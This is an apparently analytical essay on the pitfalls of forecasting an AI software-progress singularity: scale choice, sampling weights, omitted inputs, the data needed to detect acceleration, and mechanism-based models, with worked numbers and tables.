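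Whether growth is singular depends on levels of software that nobody has measured, not on the choice between similar measures. Researchers can estimate today's elasticity, but its value depends on the scale. The degree of structural sensitivity, Δ, has the same weakness when the test is whether the elasticity is above 1.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) fixes one canonical scale before testing. This makes results comparable, but the elasticity still depends on where that scale's zero is set. A better remedy is to choose the scale for its role in the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden measure an improved model by the number of copies of an old model that would speed up research as much. This measure has a natural zero and gives "twice as good" a clear meaning.

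Forecasting dated events also helps, because relabelling the scale doesn't change the time between an AI passing one test and passing a harder one. The choice of scale can still change which curves are admissible between those events. In one case, assuming convexity on a logarithmic index lowered an upper limit from 9.4 months to 7.0. Modellers should therefore repeat such calculations on at least two plausible scales.

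### Measures that become infinite too easily

Suppose an AI agent fails at 10% of tasks of one kind, and the failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten months. The average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This number grows at a rate proportional to its own square, as intelligence does in Bostrom's model of an explosion, but the singularity here means only that the agent has stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

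Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and it took physicists decades to establish that changing coordinates removes it. The result about relabelling doesn't apply to reliability and time between failures, which aren't similar measures because reliability can't exceed 100%.

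METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. In METR's formula, an infinite horizon means certain success on tasks of any length, but only of the kinds in the benchmark. Ord adds that the horizon measures duration rather than speed, so its growth seems unlikely to shorten the generation times that singular growth depends on.

Effective compute could mislead in a similar way. Even with unlimited effective compute, current training methods might not produce an AI that excels at work whose quality no algorithm can check. AI could therefore fall short of human ability in some fields despite a singularity in effective compute. A forecaster who finds a singularity in one measure should also check measures of research speed and broader ability on the same date.

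### How the weights decide the share

A claim that 80% of curves explode depends on how the modeller sampled them. In the power-law model, a curve explodes when the returns ratio r is above 1. If the modeller samples r uniformly between 0.4 and 3.6, the range Davidson and Houlden use for its starting value, 81% of the curves explode.

Here r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, but a modeller could just as naturally use 1/r, the number of doublings of effort that each doubling of software requires. If the modeller draws 1/r evenly between 0.28 and 2.5, instead of drawing r evenly, only 32.5% of the curves explode, even though the range of possible curves is the same. Drawing the logarithm of r evenly treats the two measures alike and gives 58%, which is a sensible compromise but not necessarily the true probability.

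Data narrow the disagreement but don't remove it. Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision and found a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. A normal distribution with the same interval gives 84%. Li and colleagues warn that their figures don't validate their choice of distribution.

Ecologists haven't settled how to choose the weights either. Adamson and Morozov call this an open question and describe two options. One gives equal weight to every combination of local values that an admissible curve can produce. The other, a "layer cake", gives more weight to combinations that remain possible as the error band shrinks towards the base curve.

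In the earlier example, with a base elasticity of 1.2 and a 20% error band, 17% of the combinations fall below an elasticity of 1 if all are weighted equally. If the modeller instead uses a layer cake in which 20% is two standard deviations, and ignores larger errors, the weighted share falls to about 12%. Δ then falls from 0.56 to 0.43, although the data and the admissible curves are the same.

Reporting how the share of explosive draws changes with the uncertain input is therefore more informative than reporting one total. Tadepalli finds that 49% of draws explode overall, but none do in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% do in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so readers have good reason to weight these cases differently, and the breakdown lets them use the figure that fits the estimates they trust.

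### What all the curves leave out

Testing every possible f(A) doesn't help if progress depends on something other than A. Suppose better software doesn't make research any more productive in percentage terms, but growing investment raises the growth rate of software by 6% a month. If software starts at the usual growth rate of 0.154 a month, it follows

dA/dt = 0.154 × A(1 + 0.39 log A).

This is the earlier logarithmic curve, with a starting elasticity of 1.39, but here AI contributes nothing to the acceleration. A researcher who plotted the speed of progress against A would find a perfect fit and might conclude that the feedback loop is strong.

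The difference matters once investment stops growing. If that happens after a tenfold gain in software, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate, and a thousandfold gain takes 26 months in total instead of 22. With slower growth in investment and a larger target gain, the error could be much larger.

A single record of steadily improving software can't reveal the mistake, because software passes each level only once, so some function of A always matches the record exactly. Researchers need cases in which software of the same quality improves under different conditions, for example at two laboratories with different budgets. The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose, which give research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute, would be even better because the teams wouldn't choose their own conditions.

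The feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues measure can also weaken if human judgement, experiment compute or data runs short, or strengthen if revenue from better AI pays for more chips. They cite an earlier argument that most algorithmic progress makes better use of available data, which would make a data shortage less likely. A returns curve that depends only on A averages over all these conditions, so forecasting with it means assuming that the average will continue.

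Better algorithms can also change how much compute helps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on one scale, assumes in its main estimates that algorithmic progress raises capability equally at every compute budget. It also considers progress that makes capability rise faster with compute. In that case, a new algorithm helps a company with a larger budget more, and returns measured at one budget don't apply at another. It can be hard to tell a change of method from a bend in an existing curve, as the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since early 2026 shows.

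Companies and governments can change the returns too. Li and colleagues calculate what happens if AI labour moves from capability research to other work, such as safety, while the difficulty of AI research stays the same. With their illustrative exponents, diverting a constant half of the labour only delays the singularity, from 16.7 months to about 44. If the diverted share instead rises steadily with capability, reaching 47% after a tenfold gain and 85% after a thousandfold gain, growth becomes exponential.

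The best available remedy is to model the other inputs separately and vary their future paths along with the curve. This requires data that AI companies mostly keep private, such as how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without those data, forecasters should say which conditions they hold constant.

### How much data it takes to detect acceleration

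Even when the list of curves is short, data may distinguish them too late. Li and colleagues study an observer who has to tell steady exponential progress from a power-law explosion by timing successive improvements. Under steady progress, the average wait between improvements stays the same. In an explosion, each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by

ℓ = (p − 1) × log(1 + h),

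where p is the growth exponent and h is the size of an improvement, so h = 1 means a doubling. The observer knows ℓ and the starting rate, times the first n waits, and then decides once. For small ℓ, the number of waits needed is approximately

n = (12z² / ℓ²)^(1/3).

Here z depends on the error rates the observer accepts. It is 1.645 when the chances of a false alarm and a miss are each 5%.

The cube root appears because later waits are more informative. After k improvements, the logarithms of the two possible rates differ by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to (kℓ)². The total over n waits is then proportional to ℓ²n³, and it has to reach a fixed level before the observer can decide.

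With p = 1.39 and improvements that each double software, ℓ is 0.27 and the formula gives 7.6. The exact answer is nine waits.

| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Total gain in software by then | Average time elapsed | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6 times | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17 times | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
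| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 512 times | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 100,000 times | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

The observer can detect the explosion with most of the time still left if progress consists of many small improvements, but if progress comes in doublings, the observer detects it only when software is already 512 times better and, on average, less than two months remain.

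Real observers would do worse. They see papers and model releases, not every improvement at the moment it takes effect. Li and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that observers who don't know the starting rate need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If ℓ is unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations is enough, and in the worst case a test with a 5% false-alarm rate misses at least 95% of explosions. An observer who repeats the test after every improvement also needs a stricter standard, because each repetition is another chance of a false alarm.

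The test compares only two hypotheses, and others are harder to tell apart. Suppose progress comes in doublings, and the alternative to the power curve is the logarithmic curve with the same starting elasticity. A rough calculation by the same method shows that it would take 13 or 14 doublings to tell the two curves apart with 5% errors. By then software would be about ten thousand times better, and if the power curve is correct, the singularity would be about two weeks away.

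More frequent measurements would help, as would evidence from outside the growth record. A company can observe how much research its AI systems do and how much experiments slow down when compute is short. Such evidence could reveal a strong feedback loop before the loop changes the overall trend.

Uncertainty about p also makes the average waiting time useless. The time to infinity doubles each time p − 1 halves. If a forecaster's distribution gives some weight to values of p right next to 1, as any smooth distribution around the threshold does, the chance of waiting longer than t eventually falls only in proportion to 1/t. The average wait in the model of Li and colleagues is therefore infinite, even if we count only the cases that explode.

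With their distribution for r, 7.4% of the exploding cases take more than ten years, about half as many as take more than five. If a forecaster caps waits at some long cut-off, doubling the cut-off adds about six months to the average, however long the cut-off already is. Without a cut-off, the average wait is therefore infinite. This doesn't make an early explosion unlikely, because the median wait among the same cases is only 17.3 months. Medians and probabilities by a given date avoid this problem, and they also avoid the similar problem with averaging levels of software.

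### How wide the set of curves should be

A test that admits too many curves rules out almost nothing, so Adamson and Morozov limit how sharply a curve may bend. They also describe the opposite danger, that a test admits so few curves that it repeats the assumption it was meant to examine. This happens if the modeller makes the error band much narrower than the data justify, because every admissible curve then has to follow the shape of the base curve.

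Suppose researchers know today's growth rate, 0.154 a month, and allow the returns curve's elasticity to take any value within a fixed distance of 1.39 at each level of software.

| Allowed distance from 1.39 | Time to a thousandfold gain | Is growth singular? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.5 months | Yes |
| 0.1 | 12.8 to 19.4 months | Yes, for every curve |
| 0.3 | 9.3 to 33 months | Yes, for every curve |
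| 0.5 | 7.3 to 67 months | For some curves |
| 1.0 | 4.7 months to 59 years | For some curves |

A modeller who chose a distance of 0.3 could report that every admissible curve leads to a singularity, but only because 0.3 is less than 0.39, the distance from 1.39 to the threshold of 1. This result would look more robust than it is, because existing data can't justify such a narrow range for today's elasticity, let alone for software a thousand times better.

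The table also suggests a remedy. Modellers can publish the result for a series of widths and mark where the conclusion changes, so that readers can judge whether an elasticity could plausibly move by 0.39. Past data can partly check the width. A modeller can fit the curve to data up to some year, see how wide the band must be to contain the later data, and repeat this for other years. This check is of little use for much better software, where the elasticity may change more than it has so far.

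A more flexible curve may require fewer assumptions about shape but more about other parts of the model. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the returns to training compute to diminish, they also had to assume that training uses a tenth of all research compute. Their power-law version did not require that figure.

### The case for a simple formula with a mechanism

A forecaster can honestly test a wide range of curves and still predict poorly. Ord argues that a simple model succeeds if it predicts better than the alternatives and explains why progress is so fast.

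Knowing the mechanism behind a formula can also help predict when the formula will stop working. Von Foerster's 1960 fit to world population offered no way to predict this. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that a similar pattern arose because larger populations produce more ideas, and better technology supports larger populations. That loop weakens if people have fewer children as they grow richer, which is what happened. Someone who knew the mechanism could have watched birth rates for signs that the formula would fail, rather than waiting for population to depart from the curve.

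Tadepalli makes a related argument for modelling the tasks that make up AI research. This requires more assumptions than measuring elasticities, as Cunningham and colleagues do, but it makes better use of historical data. With this approach, Tadepalli combined time horizons with the lengths of human tasks and concluded that efficiency is probably a tighter constraint than capability. A test over all rising curves could not have supported that conclusion because it cannot use either kind of data.

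This is a strong defence of the mechanisms, but a weaker one of the formulas modellers use to represent them. Automation explains why the share of research tasks that only humans can do should fall as AI improves, but not why each 1% improvement in technology should always shrink that share by the same percentage, as Tadepalli assumes. Similarly, "ideas get harder to find" is a reason to expect diminishing returns, but not a constant β.

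A modeller can use the mechanism to choose the model's inputs, then test several curves for the effect of each input. A narrow set of curves becomes more credible if the mechanism also predicts something outside the data used to fit the model. For example, if AI labour drives the loop, a company that halves the compute for its AI researchers should see progress slow by an amount the modeller can calculate in advance. If progress slows by much less, the mechanism is wrong or incomplete, which no growth curve fitted to A alone could have shown.
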